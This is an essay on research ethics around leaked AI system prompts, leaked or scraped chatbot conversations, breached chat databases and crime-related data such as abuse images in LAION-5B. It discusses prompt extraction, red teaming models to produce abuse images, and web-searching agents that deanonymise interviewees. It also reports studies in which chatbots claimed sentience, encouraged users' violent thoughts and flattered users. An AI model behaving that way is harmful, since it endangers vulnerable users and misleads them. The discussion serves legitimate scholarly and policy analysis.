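Even genuine prompts may not be typical. More than half of those in *Configuration, Not Conscience* come from Anthropic and OpenAI. General-purpose chatbots and coding assistants make up 62 of the 88 products that Lin and colleagues audited, so the audit provides little evidence about customer-service bots like WhatsApp's. Roughly 40% of the audited products had a problematic instruction, but the rate among all AI products could be higher or lower, because products with well-protected prompts may have careful developers or developers with more to hide.

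### Who could be hurt?

Developers lose some commercial secrecy when their prompts leak, because a rival can copy in seconds a prompt that may have taken a lot of work to write. Patsakis and colleagues found that browser assistants from Anthropic and Perplexity shared a striking amount of wording, although the text does not show whether either company copied the other. A researcher adds little to this loss by publishing totals or short quotations from a prompt that tens of thousands of people have already bookmarked, but reprinting whole prompts in a tidier, searchable form would add more.

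Disclosure can also weaken safeguards, because someone who has read a list of what an AI must refuse to do can look for gaps in it. This risk may be smaller than it seems, since only 56 of the 4,725 most emphatic rules that Patsakis and colleagues counted concerned harmful content. However, 639 concerned tools, and those rules can matter to an attacker too. The researchers reported totals for each company and avoided drawing attention to individual instructions that could help people bypass a safeguard.

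Researchers should treat deceptive instructions and missing safeguards differently. If a company tells its chatbot to hide that it is an AI, users have a strong interest in knowing which company did so. If a product has no rule for handling dangerous requests, naming it could help attackers more than users, so researchers should tell the developer before naming it. A product that depends on a secret prompt for its safety already has a serious weakness, but that doesn't justify making the weakness easier to exploit.

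Individual developers are the people most easily overlooked. A system prompt usually describes a company's product, but many custom GPTs are made by one person, who may have no lawyer or press office and may have included private information in the prompt. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, found developers' personal details in 2.9% of leaked prompts and access secrets in 1.6%. An access secret is a credential, such as a key, that could let a stranger use someone else's account or service.

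Those percentages are small, but the collections are large. If the same rates applied to the 1,107 custom GPT prompts in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, about 32 would contain a developer's personal details and about 18 an access secret. People who extract prompts can also expose themselves. Neumann and colleagues found some extractors' usernames and locations in the text and removed such details before analysis. They said this helped the computer group prompts by subject, but it also protects privacy, and other researchers should do it for that reason.

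A team that downloads a collection of leaked prompts should search it for personal details and credentials before anyone reads it closely, and delete what it finds. If a credential might still work, the team should warn its owner and must not test it. Researchers should also avoid sharing their own copy of the collection, because that could recirculate personal details, such as a phone number, that a developer has already persuaded a website to remove.

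### Does it matter who extracted the prompt?

Lin and colleagues and Patsakis and colleagues both state that they did not extract any prompts themselves. Lin and colleagues add that they used the prompts only for academic research. Such statements are worth making because, unlike later readers, people who extract a prompt against a developer's wishes may break the product's terms of use, and they decide to make the text public.

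The distinction matters less here than it does for a stolen database, because the original wrong is so mild. It also makes no difference to a developer whose phone number is published in a paper. Researchers can also lose the benefit of the distinction if they ask the people who maintain the collections to obtain a particular company's prompt, because that would be commissioning the extraction. Asking maintainers how they check their texts, as Lin and colleagues did, is responsible.

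Researchers who extract a prompt themselves may sometimes act better than those who download one. A team might get a company's permission to examine one product, record the date and settings, and keep the text private until the company has had a chance to respond. It would have stronger evidence than a downloaded collection can offer and would expose nobody else. A team that downloaded a thousand hobbyists' prompts without checking them for private information would be taking less care with other people's interests, even though it had extracted nothing itself.

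Extracting a system prompt without permission is harder to defend than studying one that has already leaked. The benefit would have to depend on a prompt that nobody had already disclosed or leaked, and the researchers could not argue that their study exposed nothing new.

### Does official publication remove the need?

Anthropic began publishing the system prompts for its Claude apps in 2024 and promised to log later changes. The announcement did not cover the API, the service through which other companies build on Claude, according to Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes*. xAI began publishing the system prompts for its chatbot Grok in May 2025, after an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt led it to bring up "white genocide" in replies on X without being asked.

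Researchers should use these official texts whenever they can, because the texts are genuine and dated, and researchers can read them without going against a company's wishes. A published history can also reveal changes that a company might prefer people not to notice. Neumann and colleagues traced xAI's edits over one week in July 2025. On the 9th, the company deleted an instruction that Grok should not shy away from well-supported but politically incorrect claims, and three days later it added a similar one.

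But official publication also fell short that same month. After Grok produced antisemitic posts, xAI blamed a prompt that included an instruction not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Willison found that this text was missing from the prompt history xAI had published. He thought the company's manual process for updating its public copy was inadequate and suggested automating it. Researchers who relied on the official record would have been studying the wrong instructions during the incident.

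xAI has at least made it easier to check. Willison highlights its statement that it deliberately doesn't protect its prompts, because users should be able to see what it asks Grok to do. If so, a user who obtains Grok's prompt is not defeating the developer's wishes, and the copy hardly counts as illicit-origin material at all. Anthropic's position is different, since it publishes one version and says that it does not publish the others.

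Most other AI companies disclose less to researchers than either company does. The non-profit Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta disclosed no system prompts for their leading systems. The prompts of many smaller products in the audit by Lin and colleagues are also known mainly through leaks.

Leaks would matter less if developers submitted their prompts to independent auditors before release, as Lin and colleagues suggest. The public would see whether a product had passed, but not the prompt itself. This would protect trade secrets and could satisfy many of the people in the survey who did not want the full text. It would work only if the auditors were independent of the companies and could confirm that the prompt they had approved was the one in use. The missing Grok instruction shows why that confirmation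 matters, and outsiders might still learn from a leaked copy that a company was using a different prompt.

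## May researchers study private chatbot conversations that were leaked or scraped?

Leaked conversations contain information about the people who wrote them and often about others around them, whereas leaked system prompts mostly describe a product. Researchers can usually defend studying conversations that users donated or knowingly agreed to share. It is harder to defend studying chats that users made public without realising who could find them. Using chats from breached databases is rarely justified, because volunteers can now supply much of the same evidence.

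### What real conversations reveal

Some harms develop only over long conversations that are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The researchers used an AI model to label the messages for 28 kinds of behaviour and checked a sample of the labels by hand. Users showed signs of delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged those thoughts in about a third of cases.

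Developers can use such logs to test their products. *DelusionEval* (2026) turned the transcripts of 18 users who had experienced delusional spirals into 677 conversation histories, then measured how chatbots continued them. Current chatbots still behaved in ways linked to delusion.

People confide in chatbots, so the logs are useful to researchers but dangerous to expose. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, examined the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) analysed about 180,000 ChatGPT conversations. Users disclosed health information in 38,165, and 632 contained direct clinical identifiers such as patient numbers. People also write about partners, children and colleagues, who may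 never have used the chatbot.

### Donated logs

The clearest consent comes from people who export their own history and give it to a research team. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) recruited 300 people who used their right under European data protection law to obtain a copy of their data. The donors supplied about 138,000 conversations and received $5 for them. The researchers explained the risks, did not collect the file with names and email addresses, and promised not to share the data and to delete it within three years of finishing the project.

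Their findings are relevant to users' dependence on ChatGPT. The share of conversations in which users followed at least one of its suggestions about where to take the conversation next rose from about 11% to almost 50%. Users also turned to it more for health and mental health, and more of them treated it as a companion.

Moore and colleagues also relied on volunteers. Some logs came from users or their relatives through a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit support community that removed identifying details before the researchers saw them. An ethics board approved the study, and the researchers are not releasing the full logs.

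Even donors may not know exactly what they have agreed to. For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), researchers recontacted 767 people who had donated ChatGPT histories, and linked 425 of those histories to records of their paid work on Prolific, a site that recruits research participants. The new consent form mentioned a possible link to "prior research records" but did not name the ChatGPT histories. An ethics board approved this. But the study was about people who use AI to complete paid research tasks, so some donors might well have refused if the form had been more specific.

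Anonymity can also make it impossible for people to withdraw their data. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), participants learned that they could withdraw at any time, but that the researchers could not delete a history after it was donated, because they kept no record of whose it was.

### Logs collected under notice

Other users agreed to publication in exchange for a free service. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) describes how the makers of WildChat, a public dataset of millions of conversations, offered people free access to GPT models if they agreed to share their data. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 models, collected through a website where people could try and compare the models. A notice on the site warned users that the operators collected their conversations and might distribute them.

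These users accepted that strangers might read their messages, so researchers can normally reuse the datasets without asking them again. But accepting terms is weak evidence of understanding them. Waldek and colleagues cite a study of 543 internet users, most of whom tended to ignore the terms of social networks. WildChat's users may also not have realised that the dataset would include their country, their state and a scrambled version of their internet address, which lets researchers link conversations from the same person.

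The notice may also change what people write, a criticism Karnam and colleagues make of WildChat. They add that about 99% of its 2.6 million users had fewer than ten conversations. Only 837 met the activity threshold their study set for its own donors. Researchers can use WildChat to study what many people ask, but it is a poor source on how someone comes to depend on a chatbot over two years.

### Share links that reached search engines

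ChatGPT users can create a link to a conversation, for example to send it to a friend. At the end of July 2025, *Fast Company* reported that thousands of these chats were appearing in Google searches. When sharing a chat, users could tick a box that let search engines show it, an option OpenAI removed within days of the report. *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* (Cox, 2025) reports that a researcher had copied nearly 100,000 of the chats by the time OpenAI removed the box. They included discussions of confidential contracts and relationship problems as well as requests for LinkedIn posts.

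Grok's users had agreed to even less. That August, *Forbes* reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations, and that users got no warning this could happen when they clicked the share button.

The chats remained on the web after they were removed from Google. A programmer quoted in the AI Incident Database's *I scraped every public LLM chat so you didn't have to* (2025) found that the Internet Archive had saved shared chats from several companies. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* reports more than 130,000 archived conversations. Another report in the AI Incident Database indicates that the Archive would probably have excluded the ChatGPT links if OpenAI had asked, but OpenAI had not.

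*The Washington Post* used this archive for a story in November 2025. Its reporters downloaded 93,268 ChatGPT conversations and analysed the 47,000 that were mainly in English and dated from June 2024 or later. People classified a random sample of 500 by topic, and an AI model classified 2,000. Slashdot's *Analyzing 47,000 ChatGPT Conversations Shows Echo Chambers, Sensitive Data* reports that users overwhelmingly wanted advice and companionship, not help with work. According to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Has Problems Saying No*, the reporters also counted about 17,500 replies that opened with words such as "yes" or "correct", roughly ten times the number that opened with a "no".

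That count is suggestive, but it cannot separate flattery from correct agreement, because "yes" is often the right answer. People also choose which chats to share. A year earlier, the *Post* had found a different pattern using WildChat. Willison (2024) records in *4th August 2024* that the newspaper's reporters sorted 458 queries and found that 21% were creative writing or roleplay and 18% were homework help. The two analyses differ in their categories, their dates and the people whose chats they include.

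Academics have used the archived links as well, and have published the conversations. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude, mainly by searching the Internet Archive for share links. They estimated how often each chatbot fully met its users' requests, from 67% for Perplexity to 88% for Claude. An ethics board approved the collection. The researchers used software to remove names, phone numbers and similar details, then released the dataset for non-commercial research and prohibited attempts to identify anyone.

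Yan and colleagues argue in their ethics statement that users "voluntarily generated and shared" the links, and that the research team did not bypass any login. Both points are true, but the statement omits that many users misunderstood who could find a shared chat. The researchers also count it as a scientific advantage that these users, unlike WildChat's, did not know that anyone was observing them. That lack of awareness makes the dataset more natural, but it also makes the users' consent doubtful.

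Researchers who later use the data may not notice the difficulty. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) included ShareChat in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* and described the conversations simply as "shared by the users themselves".

A researcher who counts topics in the archived chats and then deletes the chats adds little harm. Republishing full conversations adds more, since a user who deletes a share link cannot delete the copy in a dataset. At the least, researchers should check whether each link still works and leave out any chat that its user has taken down.

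### Breached databases

People whose messages leaked from a company's servers had agreed only to let the company handle them. The table gives four confirmed cases.

| Service | Date | Material exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, two AI companion apps | Found August 2025 | 43 million messages and 600,000 images and other media files from over 400,000 users |
| Chat & Ask AI, an app that connects users to several companies' models | Reported January 2026 | 300 million messages from over 25 million users, according to the person who found them |
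| My Lovely AI, a sexual companion service | April 2026 | Data on over 100,000 users, including the prompts they wrote |
| 302.ai, an AI service | Reported October 2026 | 17.6 million files, including over 144,000 chat logs |

The figures for the first case come from Daily Security Review's *AI Companion Apps Expose Millions of Intimate Messages after Unprotected Kafka Instances*, and those for My Lovely AI come from Have I Been Pwned's *My Lovely AI Data Breach*. Have I Been Pwned normally lets anyone check whether an email address is in a breach, but it blocked public searches of the My Lovely AI breach because just appearing in it could embarrass someone.

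Strangers can open an exposed database, but it's possible that none have. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that nobody had confirmed malicious access in the 302.ai case. The defence that the data was "already public" fails for many of these databases, because the person who finds one may be the first outsider to read it, and any copy they make may be the only one outside the company.

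A security check can easily become a study, as the discovery of the Chat & Ask AI database shows. A researcher called Harry found that the app's developer, Codeway, had misconfigured its storage. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*, Harry extracted and analysed a million messages from 60,000 users, some of whom had asked how to kill themselves painlessly. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) reports that Codeway fixed the problem within hours of hearing about it.

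Harry's warning protected millions of people, but this was not secondary use because Harry obtained the messages directly. A handful of records would also have proved the flaw, and Thomas and colleagues made the same objection to the group that collected 114,000 iPad users' email addresses. Harry's larger sample did reveal something important, that vulnerable people were relying on the app, but learning this required reading the messages of people in crisis without their knowledge.

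### Accessible to whom?

Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, information flows appropriately when it follows the norms of the setting where someone shared it. This is a better account than the simple division between private and public information that many defences of scraped data rely on. Describing a flow means identifying the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the kind of information and the terms on which it is shared. For example, a patient who tells a doctor about heavy drinking expects the doctor to tell a specialist, but giving the same information to an employer would break the terms on which the patient shared it.

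Chatbot users send messages to a company to get answers. Some deliberately donate their conversations to a research team, and others create share links, usually for a friend or a few colleagues. Users whose conversations are exposed in a breach did not choose to share them with anyone other than the company.

The theory is harder to apply where norms are unsettled. Many people don't know what chatbot companies do with their messages, so it is unclear which flows of information they expect. Nissenbaum also allows that a new flow can be better than the customary one if it serves the purposes of the setting. A researcher could argue that studying harmful conversations benefits chatbot users as a group. This is a reasonable argument for asking users to take part, but it does not justify studying their conversations without asking.

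The privacy scholar Michael Zimmer applied similar reasoning to social media. In 2008, researchers released data from the Facebook profiles of an entire year of students at an unnamed American university, which outsiders soon identified as Harvard. The researchers replied to critics that the information was already on Facebook. Zimmer pointed out that the student assistants who collected it might have seen profiles that were visible only within the university, so some of the data may not have been public.

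The Danish students who posted the OkCupid profiles of about 70,000 people in 2016 used the same defence, adding that they had only put the data in a more useful form. Zimmer noted that they had collected it through an OkCupid account, so they had probably included profiles that users had chosen to show only to other members. Waldek and colleagues likewise think the students mistook data they could access for public data.

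Share links are a harder case because anyone with the address could open them without an account. But Zimmer's objection still has force, since many more people could open a link than its creator had in mind. Collecting scattered chats in one searchable file also makes them much easier for strangers to find.

### Why removing names is not enough

Researchers often promise to remove names, but a long conversation can identify its writer through a combination of ordinary details. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues tested this in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), using an AI agent that could search the web. The agent extracted clues from a text, looked for people who matched them, and checked the best candidates. They tried it on interviews with 33 scientists about their use of AI, which Anthropic had published with some details removed. The researchers themselves judged that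 the agent had identified nine of the scientists correctly and two incorrectly.

The agent did far better on users of Hacker News, a technology forum, identifying 226 of 338 people at $1 to $4 per profile. Those people had linked to their LinkedIn pages, and the researchers removed the links for the test. Someone trying to stay anonymous would probably be harder to identify.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, extended the test to all 1,250 published interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. Because nobody had published the real interviewees' identities, they also generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people with public web pages. They then masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of interviews whose subjects the models had identified. At least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of them.

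These figures do not measure how easily people could be identified from private chats. The artificial interviews were based on people with an unusually large public presence, who are easier to find than most chatbot users. But the people in the real interviews were talking to an interviewer about work, whereas a private chat history may cover someone's health, family and job over several years.

Pham and colleagues used real chats to test whether an attacker who already held some conversations from known users could match anonymous conversations to the same people. The attacker could correctly match at least one conversation for up to about 10% of WildChat users, and for 50–75% of about 30 programmers in another dataset, while wrongly matching no more than 10% of people outside the known group. Rewriting the messages to hide personal details and writing style made almost no difference. Someone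 with two leaks, one with names and one without, could attempt the same kind of matching.

Wrong guesses can also do harm. Zaman and Garimella removed messages in which users stated their age, gender or similar details, then asked a model to infer those details from the remaining messages. It did well on country and gender overall, but it labelled half of the women as men, partly because it took technical topics as a sign that the user was male. If a model wrongly links someone to an embarrassing conversation, that person may find it hard to prove the conversation wasn't theirs.

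Some researchers have been reluctant to share even conversations that participants agreed to release. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) reports that its researchers could easily replace addresses but could not reliably mask details such as the year someone became an assistant professor. Researchers who use conversations without consent should be at least as cautious. They can publish totals and invented examples, but they should not publish long extracts, even with names removed.

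### What data protection law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identifiable living person, including information that is already online. Britain has its own version. Removing names takes a dataset outside these laws only if nobody is reasonably likely to be able to identify the people in it, and cheap search agents make that harder to show. A European university that downloads leaked chats normally becomes a "controller", the body responsible for how it uses them, and it must meet several requirements:

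1. It needs a legal basis. Universities usually rely on a task in the public interest, or on legitimate interests that outweigh those of the people concerned.
2. It needs a further justification for sensitive data, such as data on health, religion, politics or sex life. One covers scientific research that has a basis in EU or national law and is proportionate. Another covers data that the person has "manifestly made public", which cannot apply to a theft and is doubtful for a share link that someone meant for a friend.
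3. It must apply safeguards. Researchers should use no more data than they need, and should remove or replace identifying details where the study allows.
4. It must tell the people concerned, normally within a month, that it has their data and why. Researchers are exempt if this would be impossible, take disproportionate effort or seriously damage the study, but they must then protect people in other ways, such as by publishing a notice about the research.

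The law also makes some exceptions for research. An organisation that lawfully collected data for one purpose can often reuse it for research, which helps a chatbot company that wants to work with a university. This exception is much less helpful to someone who received stolen files, because the files were taken unlawfully. Researchers may also refuse a request for deletion if complying would seriously impair the study. A researcher could therefore be legally entitled to keep a conversation that its writer had asked them to delete, though the Menlo principles would support deleting it.

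Britain also makes some conduct a crime. Under section 170 of the Data Protection Act 2018, it is an offence to obtain personal data knowingly or recklessly without the consent of the controller, or to keep it without that consent after obtaining it. The controller here is the chatbot company, not the user. The penalty is a fine. A person has a defence if:

- obtaining the data was necessary to prevent or detect crime;
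- a law or a court required or authorised it;
- it was justified in the public interest in the particular circumstances;
- they reasonably believed that they had a legal right to the data, or that the controller would have consented;
- they acted for journalistic, academic, artistic or literary purposes, intended to publish, and reasonably believed that the public interest justified what they did.

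The last defence could protect an academic with a specific and important question, but someone who downloads a breached database to see whether it might be useful would struggle to rely on it. Section 171 makes it a separate offence to re-identify people in data from which a controller has removed identifying details. It has similar defences, and another for people who test whether the removal worked and promptly report the result to the controller or the regulator. A British team repeating the experiments on Anthropic's interviews would need to plan for section 171.

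The United States has no general federal equivalent, and the exemption for publicly available data may spare American researchers an ethics review as well. Their being free to download a leaked database is therefore little evidence that they should.

### When companies hold the only other evidence

The strongest argument for using leaked conversations is that companies otherwise control the evidence of harm to their users. beSpacific's *We analyzed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations. Here’s what people really use it for* quotes the *Post*'s observation that outsiders have little way to know how people use ChatGPT or what it tells them. Companies do publish some figures, such as OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of mental health problems and Anthropic's estimate that 2.9% of conversations with Claude involve emotional support, advice or companionship. But the companies choose what to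 count, and they have reasons to be careful about what they find. Moore and colleagues note that families and users filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025 alone, alleging harms that included delusions and suicide.

Defenders of leaked data can add that volunteers are an incomplete sample, while a breach that captures every user of an app would include people whom recruitment notices don't reach. Someone experiencing a delusion may not think they have been harmed, and people who have died cannot donate their conversations. Moore and colleagues studied only 19 people and cannot estimate how common those people's experiences are. Only four of the 300 donors in *Bowling with ChatGPT* were 65 or older, and none were under 18.

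Relatives can donate the logs of people who have died, which answers part of this argument. One participant in Moore and colleagues' study had taken their own life. Journalists had also checked some of the events that participants described, and the researchers interviewed many of the participants for a separate study. Leaked logs come without this context, so if a distressed user's messages stop, a researcher cannot tell whether the person died, recovered or switched to another app. Researchers could therefore learn from a breach how often people mention suicide to one chatbot and how it replies, but not what happened to them afterwards.

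The main remaining gap is in measuring how common rare harms are, and a leak from one app can fill it only for that app. Regulators and courts can demand records from a company without exposing its users to the public, and researchers can analyse those records under supervision. When a breach suggests that a chatbot is encouraging people to harm themselves, researchers can report the suspected harm to the company and the regulator, then test the live product with invented conversations, all without keeping the leaked messages.

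## May researchers hold data produced by or for crime?

Researchers may usually study what criminals write to each other, and may sometimes test the tools that criminals use. They should not hold images of child sexual abuse, even for a worthwhile study, unless the law specifically authorises them to. Data produced by or for crime includes three kinds of material:

- **Records of criminals' activity**, such as posts on underground forums. Possessing these is usually legal, and the main risk is to people whom the records expose.
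- **Material that is a crime to possess**, such as abuse images and some terrorist manuals. Good intentions and a secure server do not make possession lawful.
- **Tools made for crime**, such as malware, chatbots sold to fraudsters and image models that offenders have adapted to produce abuse images. The main danger is that someone will use them.

### Why abuse images are the hardest case

An image of child sexual abuse records a crime against a particular child, who may live for decades knowing that strangers are looking at it. The fact that such an image is already public does not justify holding it, because each new viewer violates the child's privacy just as the first did.

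A consequentialist could reply that the victim will never learn of one more viewing by a careful scientist, while the study might protect many other children. But researchers seldom need to look at the images, because software can find and count known ones. When a person does have to look, some child-protection organisations have trained staff and legal permission to do so.

In British law, a "legitimate reason" is a defence to possessing an abuse image. In *Atkins v DPP* (2000), the High Court accepted that genuine research could qualify, though it expected courts to be sceptical. The defence does not cover making an image, which in English law includes knowingly downloading one, so researchers who deliberately collect such images from the web have almost no protection.

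An ethics board cannot authorise a crime, but its approval can help researchers show that they had no criminal intent, as Thomas and colleagues point out, and their university may give them legal help. Thomas and colleagues also warn that a scraped collection or a data dump may accidentally contain abuse images. A team that finds any should stop work, avoid copying or forwarding them, and contact a lawyer and the national reporting body, which in Britain is the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF).

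### How Stanford searched LAION-5B

In 2022, the German non-profit LAION published LAION-5B, an index of more than five billion online images and their captions. It holds the web addresses of the images, so developers have to download the pictures themselves. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator.

In about September 2023, someone told the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, that they had found troubling content in the index and could not get anyone to act. David Thiel, who led the investigation, gave this account in Tech Policy Press' *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. The group's report, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined several methods, which let it search for abuse images ("CSAM") without viewing them:

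1. The researchers submitted web addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that calculates a digital fingerprint of each picture and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. This kind of fingerprint, a perceptual hash, barely changes when someone resizes a picture.
2. They also used cryptographic hashes, which change completely if a single byte of the file changes. These find only exact copies but almost never produce a false match.
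3. They looked for "nearest neighbours", meaning entries whose numerical descriptions were close to those of images they had already flagged.
4. They used classifiers, programs that estimate what a picture shows, to pick out other likely cases.

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection and other charities helped identify the illegal material and report the original links to law enforcement, according to Fortune (2023).

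404 Media reported that the search found 3,226 suspected abuse images and that outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. The smaller figure is more reliable, but the true number was probably higher than either, because PhotoDNA recognises only images that investigators have already recorded, and nobody could check links that had stopped working.

The count does not show how much these images contributed to what Stable Diffusion could produce. Researchers had thought that image generators made abuse images by combining what they learned from adult pornography and ordinary photographs of children. The Stanford study found a more direct source, but a model might be able to produce abuse images without it.

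The study is also an exception to the usual rule that researchers should share their data. The researchers were right to give the matching links to the authorities instead of publishing them, because offenders could have used a published list to find the material. The index was public, so an organisation with access to PhotoDNA could still check the work by repeating the search.

LAION withdrew LAION-5B and a smaller dataset, LAION-400M, around the time the study appeared. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024) reports that LAION released a cleaned version in August 2024. LAION said it had removed 2,236 links after comparing the index with lists from child-protection organisations. It could not clean the copies others had already downloaded. Anyone who had used the original index to download all the pictures probably had illegal images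 on their computers.

Similar discoveries followed. In October 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported finding more than 120 images of known victims in NudeNet, a collection of over 700,000 pictures for training software to detect nudity. More than 250 academic works had cited or used NudeNet. Some researchers who wanted to make the internet safer had probably stored abuse images without knowing it.

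In January 2026, Bloomberg reported that Amazon had found hundreds of thousands of suspected abuse images in material it had gathered for AI training. Amazon reported the images to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American reporting body, but did not say where they came from, so investigators could do little with the reports. Researchers who build image datasets should therefore record the source of every image and have an authorised service check the links before they download anything.

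### Testing whether a model can produce abuse images

Cleaning the training data does not guarantee that a model is safe, so developers also want to test it. They normally do this by red teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to make the model misbehave. But a tester who gets a model to produce an abuse image may have committed a crime.

Developers therefore rely on indirect tests. Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology to protect children, suggests that a model can produce abuse images if it can depict both children and naked adults. Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, describes early results that complicate this approach. Elissa Redmiles of Georgetown University and her colleagues removed about 94% of the training images for one concept, such as children, but the model could still produce a child wearing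 glasses. Experiments with harmless combinations like this are legal and informative, but cannot show whether a particular safeguard would stop a determined offender.

In November 2025, the British government proposed a legal defence for testers it had authorised. It argued in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) that criminal liability was preventing developers from testing their models. The defence would also cover tests for extreme pornography and for intimate images made without consent. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) adds tests of whether a model gives advice on grooming children.

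The plan became law in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, but nobody can use the defence yet. The relevant sections, in force since 29 June 2026, only let ministers create the defence through regulations, which Parliament must approve. There was no sign of any regulations by early December 2026. Once regulations are made, ministers will be able to attach conditions to each authorisation, withdraw it, and create fines for people who break the conditions.

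The main argument for the defence is that developers need permission to look for weaknesses in order to fix them, and that offenders look for the same weaknesses freely. The government also cited IWF figures showing that reports of AI-generated abuse material rose from 199 in the first ten months of 2024 to 426 in the same months of 2025. Each report refers to a web page. The number of images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560, although the number in the most severe category rose.

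There are arguments against it, or at least for keeping it narrow. A successful test creates a new abuse image, which may resemble a real child and could leak. Offenders might also pose as testers. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Mithani that a law could reduce this risk by protecting only a company's employees and contractors.

Others doubt that testing will achieve enough. In *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, the UK AI Security Institute accepts that tests before release cannot fully prevent misuse, because offenders can alter open-weight models afterwards. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that some campaigners want the government to go further, including the children's charity NSPCC, which said testing should not be optional.

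A narrow defence still seems justified, because testers can have software classify each image and delete it immediately, and an undetected weakness could affect a product with millions of users. The larger problem is that AISI expects the government to authorise only a few organisations. Independent academics would probably still depend on what developers chose to tell them, so the government should require authorised testers to publish summaries of their results.

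American testers have no federal protection, and the proposals before Congress mostly address other problems.

| Measure | Whom it protects or would protect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Arkansas's exception for testing | People who test models for this purpose | State law only, so federal prosecutors could still charge them |
| Pfefferkorn's "safe harbor" | Companies that test their own models | A proposal for Congress |
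| PROACTIV AI Data Act | Developers who follow voluntary guidelines on screening training data for known abuse images | Introduced in July 2025 and still in a Senate committee in June 2026 |
| Safe Cloud Storage Act | Cloud companies that store abuse images for the police | Passed by the Senate and sent to the House in May 2026 |

Details of the two bills come from LegiList's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025) and BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025). The PROACTIV bill would have helped LAION's developers more than a team testing Stable Diffusion.

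In January 2026, after X's chatbot Grok had produced sexualised images of people without their consent, Pfefferkorn renewed her call, urging Congress to hold immediate hearings on a safe harbor (Stanford HAI, *Riana Pfefferkorn*). She told Mithani that some people in Congress would rather punish large technology companies than help them. That is a poor reason to leave a known danger untested, since children would suffer much of the harm.

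The Justice Department could act faster by promising not to prosecute genuine testers, as it did for good-faith security research in 2022. But a later administration could withdraw the promise, so a company would be taking a risk by relying on it for a long-term testing programme.

### Terrorist material

Safety researchers may want terrorist manuals or propaganda to test whether a chatbot gives attackers useful help, or to train a filter. British law is strict about possessing such material but, unlike the law on abuse images, it explicitly provides for research.

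Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect or possess information likely to be useful to someone preparing an act of terrorism. Since 2019 it has also covered viewing such information online. The maximum sentence is 15 years. A person with a reasonable excuse has a defence, and the Act lists academic research and journalism as examples. Once a defendant has produced enough evidence to raise the defence, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

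This protects a university team with a documented project fairly well. It is less clear whether "academic research" covers a company's safety test or the work of an independent researcher, who might have to rely on the general idea of a reasonable excuse.

A defence also does not prevent an arrest. In 2008, police held Rizwaan Sabir, a master's student at the University of Nottingham, for about a week after he downloaded an al-Qaeda training manual from an American government website for his research. They released him without charge and later paid him £20,000. His case shows why researchers should get approval and tell their university before they download such material. Universities UK, which represents British universities, advises keeping it on a secure university server, where the university can confirm what the material is for.

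Researchers may also have a duty to report what they learn. In Britain it can be an offence to withhold information that might help prevent an attack. Thomas and colleagues advise researchers who promise confidentiality to be sure they are willing to keep the promise, even if this means breaking the law. Researchers who interview extremists about their use of AI should therefore say at the outset that they will report a planned attack.

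### Forum posts and criminal chatbots

Underground forums show how criminals talk about AI when they do not think a researcher is listening. Researchers who study them covertly do so without consent, which the British Society of Criminology allows when the ends might justify the means. That standard is loose because most researchers believe their ends are worthwhile. An ethics board should ask what the team expects to learn and why published reports on the same forums would not be enough.

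Thomas and colleagues warn that exposing members of an online drug market in the Philippines in 2016 could have led to their deaths, because people suspected of using or selling drugs were being murdered there. On any forum, some members will be teenagers or curious visitors, and some posts will contain victims' stolen details. The Conti researchers' rule against naming anyone is a sensible minimum. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre goes further and shares its collection of forum posts only with researchers who sign a legal agreement.

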